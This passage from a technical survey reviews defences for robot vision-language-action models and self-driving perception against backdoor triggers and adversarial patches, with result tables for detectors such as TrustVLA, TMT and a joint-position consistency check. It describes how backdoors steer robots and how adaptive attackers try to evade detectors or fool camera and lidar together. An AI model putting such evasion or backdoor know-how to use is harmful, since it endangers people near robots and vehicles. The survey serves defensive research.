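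An everyday object can also defeat this method if its features lie close to those of similar harmless objects. The method is harder to use on robots because a new task also produces unfamiliar features. *TMT* shows this with Deep SVDD, a related detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the clean ones. With clean examples of every task available, Deep SVDD flagged 61.8% of trials with one backdoor trigger and 4.0% of clean trials. On tasks missing from its training, it flagged 42.86% of both the triggered and the clean trials, so its alarms did not distinguish between them.

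*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its detector records how strongly an image matches each of a fixed set of text descriptions. It then measures how far this profile lies from those of clean images and how much it shifts when the image changes slightly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on models that match images with text, which are related to the visual encoders in many VLAs. The attacks were digital alterations to small image collections, so how well the method works against a printed patch is unknown.

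### PhysPatch and the defences that remove patches

Some driving researchers use multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text, to describe a road scene and plan the next move. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make such models report a stop sign that was not there, using a patch much harder to notice than coloured noise. The patch starts from the scene's own pixels, changes each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255, and covers about 1% of the image. They computed the patches on publicly available image encoders and then tested them on other models, using 992 photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset.

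The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence | JPEG compression | SAC | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 37.2 | 33.6 | 32.1 | 12.2 |
| QVQ-Plus | 29.2 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 7.6 |

SAC and PAD both try to find the patch and remove it. SAC uses a network trained on examples of patches, and it did barely better than JPEG compression, perhaps because those examples were more conspicuous than this patch. PAD, which needs no examples, searches for regions that have little in common with their surroundings in content and texture, then outlines them with a general-purpose segmentation model. It cut the attack's success by roughly half to two-thirds. The comparison measured only attack success, not how often PAD would remove something the driver needs, such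 as a real stop sign.

Guo and colleagues did not test Jedi, LGS or SpaNN. A patch this faint adds little entropy and few sharp edges, so the two pixel methods, Jedi and LGS, would probably work poorly against it. The results are also weak evidence about any particular car. The researchers tested general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 because they considered models built specifically for driving too narrow to be representative. In the main tests, they edited stored photographs, and no vehicle acted on the models' answers.

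### Finding a backdoor trigger by covering parts of the image

*TrustVLA*, released in July 2026, detects a backdoor trigger from the model's internal response to it. It assumes the operator can read the model's internal signals and collect a few clean episodes, but has never seen the trigger.

1. **Calibrate.** Run the model on clean episodes and calculate the suspicion score described in step 2. Set the alarm threshold a little above nearly all of the clean scores.
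2. **Score each new image.** At every layer, use the model's own output stage to convert the vector for each image tile into numerical support for each word in its vocabulary. Add this up to get the total evidence E. With a vocabulary of V words, the uncertainty for that tile is

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

The uncertainty is one half when there is no evidence and approaches zero as evidence accumulates. The suspicion score adds three measurements, each relative to its normal value: how low the uncertainty falls, how much evidence builds up across the layers, and how unevenly uncertainty is spread over the image at the first layer.

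3. **Find the region.** If the score exceeds the threshold, list the tiles that receive unusually high attention in the late layers compared with all layers. Combine them into small candidate regions of at most 16 tiles, about 6% of the image. Cover each candidate in turn and recalculate the score. Accept a region only if covering it brings the score back to normal, and prefer small regions with a large effect.
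4. **Repair the image.** Fill in the chosen region using the surrounding pixels (inpainting), and give the repaired image to the model. If no region passes step 3, hand over to a fallback.

Attention alone would be a poor way to choose the region in step 3, because the bowl the robot is reaching for also attracts attention. Covering the trigger should bring the suspicion score back to normal, but covering the bowl should not. In a separate test, choosing the region by attention alone gave an average success rate of 74.0% with the trigger present, compared with 88.4% for the full procedure.

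*TrustVLA* describes the main sign of a backdoor as uncertainty that becomes nearly uniform across the image. But four of the five statistics behind the score measure the overall level of uncertainty or evidence, and only the first-layer statistic measures how it is spread. The tests therefore support the score more directly than they support this explanation of it.

The main tests used OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator with two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE. INFUSE survives later fine-tuning on clean data. Attack success means the share of the model's normal task success that the trigger destroys. It was 100% for both backdoors without a defence, and the defence reduced it to an average of 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. Task success without the trigger stayed between 92.4% and 99.0% across the four suites, close to the undefended level. The detector caught 3,989 of 4,000 triggered episodes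 and raised no alarm in 4,000 clean ones.

Most of the remaining failures came from covering the wrong area. Supplying the trigger's true location raised average success under BadVLA from 90.2% to 96.1%. Cluttered scenes were the hardest, because the repair can erase something the task requires.

On clean runs, where the defence only calculates the score, it added between 6.1 and 20.8 milliseconds to a model call that takes just over 100 milliseconds. On triggered runs, where it also searches and repairs, it added an average of 15.7 to 50.3 milliseconds per call, although only 2.7% to 7.5% of those calls involved a search. If the searches account for the extra time, each one took roughly 0.4 seconds, during which an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second would travel 12 centimetres. An operator might therefore want the arm to pause as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

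*TrustVLA* also reports a test on a real arm running π0.5, with a purple wooden block in front of the camera as the trigger and 30 trials per setting. When stacking blocks, the backdoored model succeeded in 28 trials without the trigger, one with it, and 24 with both the trigger and the defence. When putting toy strawberries in a bowl, it succeeded in 17, one and 15 trials respectively. The samples are small, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

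In a smaller test on stored signals, increasing the number of clean examples from five to 40 reduced the false-alarm rate from 17.2% to 2.5%. The detector caught every trigger in both cases.

### Detecting a backdoor during an unfamiliar task

A useful robot will meet tasks that its operator did not include in the calibration. *TMT*, released in October 2026, addresses this with two scores, one for the vectors that enter the language model and one for how they change inside it:

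1. Run the suspect model without a trigger on a few tasks and record its internal signals.
2. Train a small network to recognise familiar input vectors. Training mixes the vectors X with random noise ε and teaches the network f to predict ε − X. When there is no noise in the mixture, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages to zero. The score is therefore

$$s=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

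where c is the average vector from the previous call to the model, N is the number of vectors and d is their length. Familiar inputs give a score near zero.

3. Train a second network to predict how the vectors change between each layer and the next.
4. Continue to monitor the familiar tasks until the first score flags a suspicious run and the prediction errors from step 3 confirm it. Choose the pair of neighbouring layers with the most abnormal error, and monitor that pair from then on.
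5. Set a threshold for each score using clean runs held back from training, and raise an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold.

Because of step 4, the results on unfamiliar tasks describe a detector that has already caught the backdoor once, on a familiar task, and used that incident to choose which layers to monitor. A newly installed detector would not have that advantage.

The main test ran a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite, using three to train the detector and seven to test it. *TMT* also adapted and ran *TrustVLA*, and the table includes those results. False-alarm rates are per trial.

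| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect on the robot | *TMT*: attacks detected / false alarms | *TrustVLA*: attacks detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | Fails the task | 100% / 0.57% | 100% / 0.57% |
| GoBA | A physical object in the scene | Pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% / 8.57% | 18.00% / 50.86% |
| DropVLA | Red dot and the word "carefully" | Opens the gripper | 73.60% / 0% | 0.40% / 0.40% |

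Monitoring the layers matters most on unfamiliar tasks, where the first score alone detected only 0.57% of GoBA attacks and the layer-to-layer score detected 83.43%. On DropVLA, the detector's AUROC rounded to 1.000, but it missed more than a quarter of the attacks because its alarm threshold was too high.

Among the attacks it detected, *TMT* raised the alarm for GoBA almost as soon as the trigger appeared, but took an average of 5.68 model calls for DropVLA. Each call produces a whole action chunk, so the gripper could have opened long before the alarm.

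*TrustVLA*'s detector performs poorly against GoBA even when it has clean examples of every task, catching 18.6% of attacks and flagging 22.2% of clean trials. Unfamiliar tasks therefore can't be the main explanation. More likely, GoBA makes the robot competently carry out a different task, which may look normal inside the model, whereas BadVLA disrupts the robot's behaviour altogether. A rival group ran this comparison and described it as post hoc, so it needs independent confirmation, though their version of the defence did match the original's strong results on BadVLA.

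*TMT* also worked on a real WidowX arm running π0.5. In one example, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of the carrot it had been told to move. After training on two tasks, the detector caught every attack on two others and raised no false alarms, with 30 trials per test task. However, a much simpler anomaly detector that used only the robot's state did equally well, so this test gives no evidence that monitoring the model's internals was necessary.

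The detector in *TMT* does not repair the image as *TrustVLA* does, so the robot needs a fallback when the detector raises an alarm. *TMT* also proposes retraining the model to ignore the trigger. This requires pairs of matching scenes with and without the trigger, which an operator can produce only after identifying the trigger.

### Why a backdoor and a patch may leave different traces

A backdoored model has learned a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's chosen behaviour. In *TrustVLA*'s simplified account, when the trigger appears, the shortcut adds the same component to the vectors for many parts of the image, so parts that normally differ become more alike. The trigger can be plain because the model learned to respond to it during training.

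A patch optimised at test time targets a model whose weights nobody has tampered with, so it must produce the wrong action through features the model already uses. This often takes an unusual pattern of pixels. The patch's effect inside the model depends on what the attacker optimised. For instance, Xu and colleagues' patch pushes the image vectors away from their usual values, while Yin and Zhang's draws the model's attention to itself. A detector that recognises one of these effects may miss the other.

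An adaptive attacker can keep adjusting a patch until the suspicion score falls, but a backdoor attacker has to build the evasion into the model during training. *TrustVLA* tested two backdoors trained to imitate clean scores, and the detector still caught all 50 triggered episodes for each.

The patches of Lu and colleagues also concentrate attention on a small area, so covering that area might restore a normal score, as it does for a backdoor trigger. But the defense searches for that area only after the score has raised an alarm, and the score was designed around BadVLA and INFUSE, so it may not flag these patches.

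Published tests of both methods cover backdoors but not optimised patches. *TMT* tested three backdoors. *TrustVLA* tested backdoors and also plain white and grey squares, which had no effect on the model and caused no false alarms in 40 episodes. TrustVLA succeeded against the BadVLA backdoor but did badly on GoBA, another backdoor, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect an optimised patch.

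## Checking what the camera reports against other sensors

A detector can compare the camera's output with readings from a sensor the attacker has not affected, instead of examining only the image. To avoid an alarm, the attacker must then make the false camera output agree with those readings or alter them too.

Suppose the camera estimates the distance to an obstacle as c, a second sensor measures it as s, and the true distance is d. The detector raises an alarm when c and s differ by more than a tolerance τ. If the attacker cannot affect s, and s is never wrong by more than e, then every attack that avoids an alarm satisfies

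$$|c-d|\le |c-s|+|s-d|\le \tau+e$$

Comparing the camera with another sensor limits the error an attack can cause, even when the comparison misses the attack. If the tolerance is two metres and the other sensor is accurate to within half a metre, an undetected attack can shift the camera's estimate by at most 2.5 metres. Too small a tolerance would cause false alarms, because healthy sensors also disagree. The limit disappears if the attacker can alter the other sensor's reading, and it does not apply to anything that only the camera measures, such as the colour of a traffic light.

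### Comparing a robot's joints with its image

Proprioception gives a robot arm a convenient second source to check the camera against. Jiahao Wang, Han Xu and Ming Li use it in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the model represents the robot. One of the patches by Wang, Han and colleagues produces features like a robot arm's at the patch's location, as if a second arm had appeared, although its objective was only to change the model's actions. VLA-Hijack, another patch attack from 2026, suppresses the real arm's features and also disturbs much of the rest of the image.

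In both cases, the joint readings stay correct. The detector uses them to predict where the arm should appear, then measures how far the arm-like features lie from that place:

1. Take a set of points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D models. Calculate where each point is in space from the joint readings, and project it onto the image using the camera's known position and lens parameters. Mark every image tile that contains at least one projected point.
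2. Before deployment, collect the vectors for marked tiles from clean recordings (1,000 frames per LIBERO suite) and calculate their mean μ_R and covariance Σ_R. Do the same for the unmarked tiles to describe the background.
3. For each tile k in a new image, measure how far its vector z_k lies from the typical robot vectors:

$$D_R(z_k)=(z_k-\mu_R)^{\top}\Sigma_R^{-1}(z_k-\mu_R)$$

The covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where robot vectors normally vary a lot. The same calculation gives the distance D_B from the background. The tile's robot-likeness is r_k = D_B(z_k) − D_R(z_k), which is high when the vector fits the robot better than the background.

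4. Convert the robot-likeness scores into weights that add up to one, with a constant T that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

5. Calculate the alarm score from the distance between each tile's centre p_k and the nearest marked tile:

$$D_{PV}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k \min_{j\,\in\,\text{marked}}\lVert p_k-p_j\rVert^2}$$

Marked tiles add nothing to the score because their distance is zero. If a patch eight tiles from the arm receives half the weight and the arm receives the rest, the score is about 5.7 tile widths. If the patch receives only 5%, the score is still about 1.8, because squaring the distance gives remote tiles more influence.

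When the score exceeds the alarm threshold, the defence tries to cancel the patch's effect. It measures how strongly each pixel influences the score, averaging over 16 noisy copies of the image to steady the estimate. The real arm also influences the score, so the defence excludes the tiles where the joint readings place the arm. It then masks the remaining tiles one at a time, starting with the most influential, and recalculates the score after each. It stops when the score falls below the threshold or it has masked a set number of tiles. A masked tile receives no attention anywhere in the visual encoder, so it can no longer affect the vectors for other tiles.

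The method requires no examples of attacks or changes to the model's weights, but the operator needs access to the visual encoder. Wang, Xu and Li call the method lightweight without giving timings. Scoring a clean frame adds little computation beyond the encoder's normal work. Masking is likely to take much longer, because it requires 16 gradient calculations and another pass through the encoder for each masked tile.

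### How the joint check compares with image-only detectors

Wang, Xu and Li compared their detector with five that use only the image. Four were described earlier: Jedi, local gradients smoothing (LGS), feature squeezing and deep k-nearest neighbours. The version of deep k-nearest neighbours used here measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. The fifth, ARMOR, checks for the unusual attention patterns that patches cause in transformers. For each attack and LIBERO suite, the researchers scored 280 clean frames and 280 attacked ones. They also added their own attack, which puts a second, natural-looking robot arm in the scene.

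The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the four suites.

| Model | Attack | Deep kNN | Feature squeezing | ARMOR | Jedi | LGS | Joint check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.992 |
| OpenVLA | UPA-RFAS (Lu and colleagues) | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.853 | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.999 |
| OpenVLA | UMA (Wang and colleagues) | 0.958 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.984 | 0.458 | 0.999 |
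| OpenVLA | UADA (Wang and colleagues) | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.829 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.998 |
| OpenVLA | UPA (Wang and colleagues) | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.990 |
| OpenVLA | TMA (Wang and colleagues) | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.959 | 0.983 | 0.379 | 0.998 |
| OpenVLA | EDPA (Xu and colleagues) | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.851 | 0.979 | 0.445 | 0.995 |
| OpenVLA | Second arm | 0.781 | 0.533 | 0.509 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.974 |
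| π0 | VLA-Hijack | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.921 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| π0 | UPA-RFAS (Lu and colleagues) | 0.998 | 0.566 | 0.439 | 0.971 | 0.765 | 0.986 |
| π0 | EDPA (Xu and colleagues) | 1.000 | 0.711 | 0.513 | 0.985 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| π0 | Second arm | 0.713 | 0.621 | 0.477 | 0.497 | 0.543 | 0.950 |

Against patches, the joint check is modestly better than deep kNN on OpenVLA and slightly worse on π0. The gap on OpenVLA is clearer in each detector's worst suite. Under TMA, for example, deep kNN scores 0.789 in its worst suite, while the joint check scores at least 0.995 in every suite. LGS scores below 0.5 against three of the OpenVLA patches, which means it tended to rate attacked frames as less suspicious than clean ones. The researchers observe that patches made for OpenVLA look smoother and more natural than those made for π0, which would explain why a method based on sharp edges does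 so badly.

The detectors' scores differ much more on the second arm. Because it has no strange texture, the four methods other than deep kNN perform close to chance, whereas the joint check scores at least 0.95 on average. The attack also suits the joint check, which looks for arm-like features in the wrong place. A natural-looking object that did not resemble a robot would be a harder test.

Some of the baseline figures may be wrong. On OpenVLA, Jedi and LGS each have the same average and worst-suite score under UPA as under UPA-RFAS, which suggests that someone copied one attack's figures into the other's row. The joint check's figures differ between the two attacks, so such an error would not affect its results.

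To choose an alarm threshold without using real attacks, Wang, Xu and Li pasted random-noise patches onto clean images and allowed at most 5% of these to raise an alarm. At that threshold, the detector flagged an average of 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with per-frame false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9% respectively. It did worst on the Long suite, where it flagged about 92% of attacked frames on either model. The detector also worked under new lighting and backgrounds without recalibration, with AUROC between 0.905 and 1.000 across the attacks and suites.

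### Whether the robot completes its task

The same researchers ran 100 closed-loop episodes per suite for each attack. Across the seven patches, OpenVLA's average success rate was between 0% and 5% without the defence and between 60% and 65% with it. When there was no attack, its success rate was 68% with or without the defence. With the second arm in view, the defence raised success from 4% to 60%. On π0, VLA-Hijack reduced average success from 92% to 21%, and the defence restored it to 89%. The other two patches reduced π0's average success only to 76% and 82% without the defence.

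Wang, Xu and Li describe these episodes as having "adversarial attacks detected by our VPC detector" (VPC is their name for the joint check), so they may have left out episodes in which the detector raised no alarm. If they did, the results measure recovery after a successful detection and overstate how well the whole defence works. The overstatement is probably small, because an episode contains many frames and the detector flags most of the attacked ones.

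OpenVLA with the joint check completed 62% of tasks under a patch made by Xu and colleagues' method, compared with 34.2% for their hardened encoder. The comparison is rough because the two groups computed their patches separately. Yin and Zhang's hardened model did better than either.

Wang, Xu and Li also tested the defence on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA, instructed to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and five of 20 with the UPA patch. With the defence, the detector caught the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one task and one patch. The researchers do not report the detector's false alarm rate on the real arm.

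### Attackers who know about the joint check

In two further tests, Wang, Xu and Li assumed the attacker knows about the defence. They started from UADA, which maximises the error in the robot's actions, and added a penalty whose strength the attacker could adjust.

One version penalised any change to the features of the real arm. With a weak penalty, the patch still caused failures. As the penalty increased, the patch preserved more of the arm's features but became less effective, until it affected the robot little more than a patch of random noise did. This suggests that the attack works partly by disturbing how the model represents the arm, which supports the idea behind the defence.

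The more direct version added the alarm score to the attacker's objective as a penalty. The trade-off was similar. A patch made with a weak penalty misled the robot but triggered the detector, and one made with a strong penalty avoided the detector but was nearly harmless.

Both results are encouraging because the attacker in the more direct test had full knowledge of the detector. But the researchers adapted only one attack, on one model, using the Spatial suite alone. A different starting attack might mislead the model while leaving the arm's features intact, and a patch that evades the detector on some frames but not others might still do harm.

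### Attacks and faults that the joint check cannot separate or detect

The joint readings cover only the arm, so an attack that changes only how the model represents an object could leave the score normal while the arm moves towards the wrong thing. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this, but argue that such an attack would transfer less well to other tasks because it needs detailed knowledge of the task and objects. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants one patch to work on many robots, but less reassuring for a robot that repeats the same job every day in view of visitors. Backdoors such as GoBA could also leave the score normal, since they need not disturb how the model represents the arm.

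A patch on the arm itself could also be a problem. The researchers tested patches at 50 positions and found that detection remained good near the arm, with an AUROC of at least 0.902 for patches one to three tiles away, but they give no figures for patches that overlap it. Arm-like features inside the marked region do not add to the alarm score, and the masking step does not change that region. The detector might still catch such a patch through its effects elsewhere in the image, as it does with VLA-Hijack, but this needs testing.

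The projection from joints to image assumes that the camera has a fixed, known position relative to the robot's base. Tae and Lee's patch altered only the image from the camera on the robot's wrist, so a check on the fixed camera would not examine the attacked image. A wrist camera would require a different version of the check because the gripper stays in almost the same place in its view.

Knocking the camera shifts the arm in the image but does not change the prediction from the joint readings. Wang, Xu and Li present detecting this as an extra use for their method. In simulation, it distinguished frames from a camera rotated by five degrees from normal frames with an AUROC of about 0.95 on both models. A robot should probably pause if its camera has moved, but the operator cannot tell from the score alone whether someone has left a patch on the bench or bumped the tripod. A delay between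 the camera and the joint readings would cause a similar mismatch whenever the arm moves.

The method also relies on correct joint readings. Someone with access to the robot's software could falsify them, and a worn or faulty joint sensor could cause false alarms.

### Comparing cameras with lidar and radar

A self-driving vehicle can measure its own movement internally, but not that of the cars and pedestrians around it, so it has to compare sensors that all observe the same road. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. A printed patch changes a surface's colour but hardly changes its shape, so it usually has little effect on lidar or radar measurements.

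Many self-driving systems already use sensor fusion, which merges the inputs from these sensors into one answer. A consistency check instead keeps each sensor's answer separate and raises an alarm if they disagree. A fusion network can rely so heavily on one sensor that a correct reading from another has little effect on the result.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues found this imbalance in five models that combine camera and radar data (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They altered the recorded data from one sensor at a time. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image badly damaged object detection and depth estimation, even though the radar data was correct. Changes to the radar data had much less effect, particularly on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' dependence on detailed camera features and their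 filtering of sparse radar points. The study used general image disturbances rather than optimised patches, and no vehicle acted on the models' output.

Closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator show a similar weakness in end-to-end driving. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that also use lidar, but left the lidar data unchanged. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Continuous blur, of the kind that sound waves can cause, cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring one frame in 11 still cut Transfuser's score to 36. These figures come from a single route, and some are erratic. For example, Interfuser scored higher under certain attacks than without any, because it normally drove so cautiously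 that it ran out of time.

Researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence without testing it. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 papers on attacks against the perception of self-driving vehicles. Sixteen proposed a defence based on several sensors, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack they studied. Only seven of the 48 attacked systems that fuse sensor data, and some of those altered just one of the sensors.

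### What to do when two sensors disagree

A direct check between camera and lidar uses the sensors' known positions to match each part of the image with points in the lidar data. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) proposes such a check against its own attack, which uses a material to hide parts of the roadside from lidar so that the vehicle misjudges its location. The camera still detects the material's surface where the lidar detects nothing.

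Lidar and cameras also disagree when nobody is attacking them. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a paper on attacks that use mirrors to mislead lidar, gives two examples. In the dark, a camera can miss an obstacle that lidar detects clearly. A reflective road sign can be conspicuous in the image but produce few lidar points. A monitor that treated every object detected only by lidar as a phantom would discard real obstacles in the dark, which is more dangerous than having no monitor.

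Detecting a disagreement is therefore easier than deciding which sensor to trust. The vehicle can slow down after an alarm without knowing which sensor is right, but removing an object from the planner's list requires much stronger evidence. A third sensor can help if it works differently from the other two, and *Seeing is Deceiving* suggests a thermal camera, which measures emitted heat. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately, so that darkness, for example, lowers the weight given to the camera. None of these suggestions comes with detection and false-alarm figures like those for the joint check on robot arms.

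Some newer detectors compare several cameras, or several models, instead of different types of sensor. The detector in *AD²* takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. One transformer compares the three views and another compares the two moments, then a classifier labels the current images as normal or as one of three known attacks. Sahu and colleagues report no errors on 4,450 test samples, at 0.16 milliseconds per sample. The detector doesn't need access to the driving model's internals, which makes it one of the few monitors that suit end-to-end systems.

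The classifier may have achieved its perfect score by learning what each type of attack does to an image, rather than by comparing cameras. The test used the same three types of attack as the training data (blur, electromagnetic interference and digitally added ghost objects), and the attacks altered the images in recognisable ways. Sahu and colleagues did not test printed patches, unfamiliar attacks or an attacker who knew about the detector. They tested the detector on recorded frames and left connecting its alarm to a safe stop for future work.

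*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs an object detector, which draws boxes, and a segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same image. If an attacker's patch makes the detector miss a car that the segmentation model still outlines, the mismatch reveals the attack. The method needs only one camera, but a patch that hides the car from both models produces no mismatch.

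### Checking how objects move

A system can also compare what the camera reports from one frame to the next. A real car does not vanish, jump several metres to the side or move like a pedestrian. This check can reveal an attack even with a single camera, because the attacker has to keep the false result plausible over many frames.

PercepGuard, a 2023 method, checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. It feeds the sequence of boxes around the object into a neural network that predicts what kind of object would move like that. If the camera's detector labels something a pedestrian but the boxes follow the path of a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. In a small independent test, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) made a detector label cars as pedestrians in 147 sequences. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct,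 was 0.781. The test came from a group with a rival method, an image-based defence proposed in the same paper, which scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

*AdROD* (2026) addresses attacks that make an object disappear. Its authors found that a detector often recognises a patched stop sign from a distance, then loses it once the car comes within the patch's effective range. *AdROD* follows each object with a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting an object's next state from noisy observations. The filter keeps this state:

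$$[x,\,y,\,w,\,h,\,\dot{x},\,\dot{y},\,\dot{w},\,\dot{h}]$$

The first four values are the centre, width and height of the object's box in the image, and the rest are their rates of change. If the detector loses a tracked object, the filter keeps predicting where the box should be. *AdROD* treats the loss as ordinary flicker if the detector finds the object again within a short window, and otherwise issues a warning.

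The method can track an object only after the detector has found it, so it misses a patch that hides a sign throughout the approach. *AdROD* argues that real attacks are usually imperfect enough to allow some early detections. Ordinary detector errors can also cause false warnings, such as when the detector loses a real object for a while or a false detection disappears. A longer window would reduce these warnings but delay the response. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 14 metres for each second of delay.

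The patches described in *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seem likely to produce the sudden loss that *AdROD* looks for. They stay harmless until coloured light falls on them or a particular object appears nearby, and can then hide a sign that the car was already tracking. *SwitchPatch* also cites work on very brief attacks by Ben Nassi and others, who misled driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye with images that appeared for only a split second. Ignoring objects until they have stayed in view for some time would filter out such images, but it would also delay braking for a child who has just run into the road. Nassi's group proposed a different defence, GhostBusters, which uses only the camera.

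Engineers can apply similar checks to lidar. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses motion to predict which objects should be present and compares them with those lidar detects. A phantom car that suddenly appears in the middle of the road fails this check because no earlier motion explains its position. The paper leaves attacks that continue over successive frames to future work, although attackers would naturally respond to the check with such attacks.

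Other lidar defences use shadows and gaps. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so no points should appear directly behind it. If they do, the object may be a phantom. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes several defences that use such patterns to remove false points before object detection. These defences are better suited to injected points than to a real object with a misleading shape, which blocks the laser like any other object.

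An attacker can also optimise for consistent motion. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on systems that use a camera to follow a target, such as a drone following a person. The attack adjusts one pattern against a tracker, an object detector and a human posture model together, so that their outputs agree and change smoothly over time. This targets the assumptions behind methods such as PercepGuard and PhySense, a related defence that also considers an object's shape and its interactions with other objects. Comparing more models or frames makes the attack harder, but all the evidence still comes from the attacked camera.

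### Using a map or the vehicle's own movement

A stored map can provide evidence from before the attack. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera does not detect one, the car can slow down until another source confirms whether the sign is there. A sign that the camera detects but the map lacks is harder to judge, because an attacker may have placed it or it may belong to roadworks that began that morning. Maps also do not include moving objects, so they cannot help detect a patch that hides a pedestrian.

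A vehicle must know its position to use the map, and attackers can target its position estimate too. *DisorientLiDAR* attacks the estimate through lidar, and the studies reviewed by Khan and colleagues include attacks on satellite positioning. A map check that takes its position from the attacked sensor may pass because the camera's report matches the map of the wrong street.

A more local check uses vehicle dynamics. Engineers can predict how the vehicle should move over the next moment from its steering angle, speed and acceleration, then compare the prediction with what its sensors measure. SAVIOR, a 2020 method cited in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), uses these physical relationships to detect attacks. If the camera indicates that the lane has moved half a metre to the left while the wheels and motion sensors record straight driving, something is probably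 wrong.

*An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) applies a related idea to perception, combining a physics-based model of the vehicle's behaviour with machine learning. The paper tests this framework on a small experimental vehicle by blinding a depth camera. Blinding is easier to detect than a convincing false image because it changes the camera's output abruptly.

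A roadside patch cannot alter a vehicle's wheel speed, just as it cannot alter a robot's joint readings, so an attacker who changes only the scene has trouble making the camera's estimate of the vehicle's movement match the wheel sensors. But the check covers only the vehicle's movement, so it would not detect a patch that hides a stopped lorry until the car hit it.

### Attacks that mislead both sensors

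A camera and a lidar can fail together if the attacker changes something that both of them measure. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses an object's shape. Stickers alter colour, which lidar barely registers, and injected laser points do not reliably mislead camera models. Changing the shape alters both the pattern of light in the image and the position of the lidar points, so the researchers could optimise one shape against both networks. The result looked like an ordinary object with slight wear or damage.

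They tested the attack on 100 recorded driving scenes, adding the object digitally. The object evaded both sensors more than 91% of the time for each type of object and fusion system. They also 3D-printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove a real vehicle around it. The vehicle's lidar system detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube. They then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road. A small printed traffic cone evaded both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20.

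In simulation, a vehicle controlled by Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Camera and lidar had each missed the altered cone in every frame before their results were fused, so a consistency check between them would have raised no alarm.

The attacker needed full knowledge of the perception models, though shapes made for one fusion system still worked on others about 75% of the time. The researchers tested what are now older models, which combine camera and lidar results by fixed rules rather than learning how to fuse them. Still, the experiments disprove the general claim that an attacker cannot mislead both sensors at once.

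An attacker can sometimes alter the lidar data alone and still have the camera and lidar appear to agree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that adds false lidar points along the line of sight to a real object. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so the image of a real car is consistent with a false lidar car nearer or farther away on the same line.

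Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack in which camera and lidar both report a pedestrian who is not there. They inserted pictures of real pedestrians into recorded images and added matching clusters of lidar points in the same places. The simulation tests how fusion handles two false readings that agree, but not the difficult step of producing them on a road. They do not claim that the attack would work physically in all conditions. A real attacker would have to align the two signals in space, and in time to within tens of milliseconds, while the car carrying both sensors is moving.

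### What independence requires

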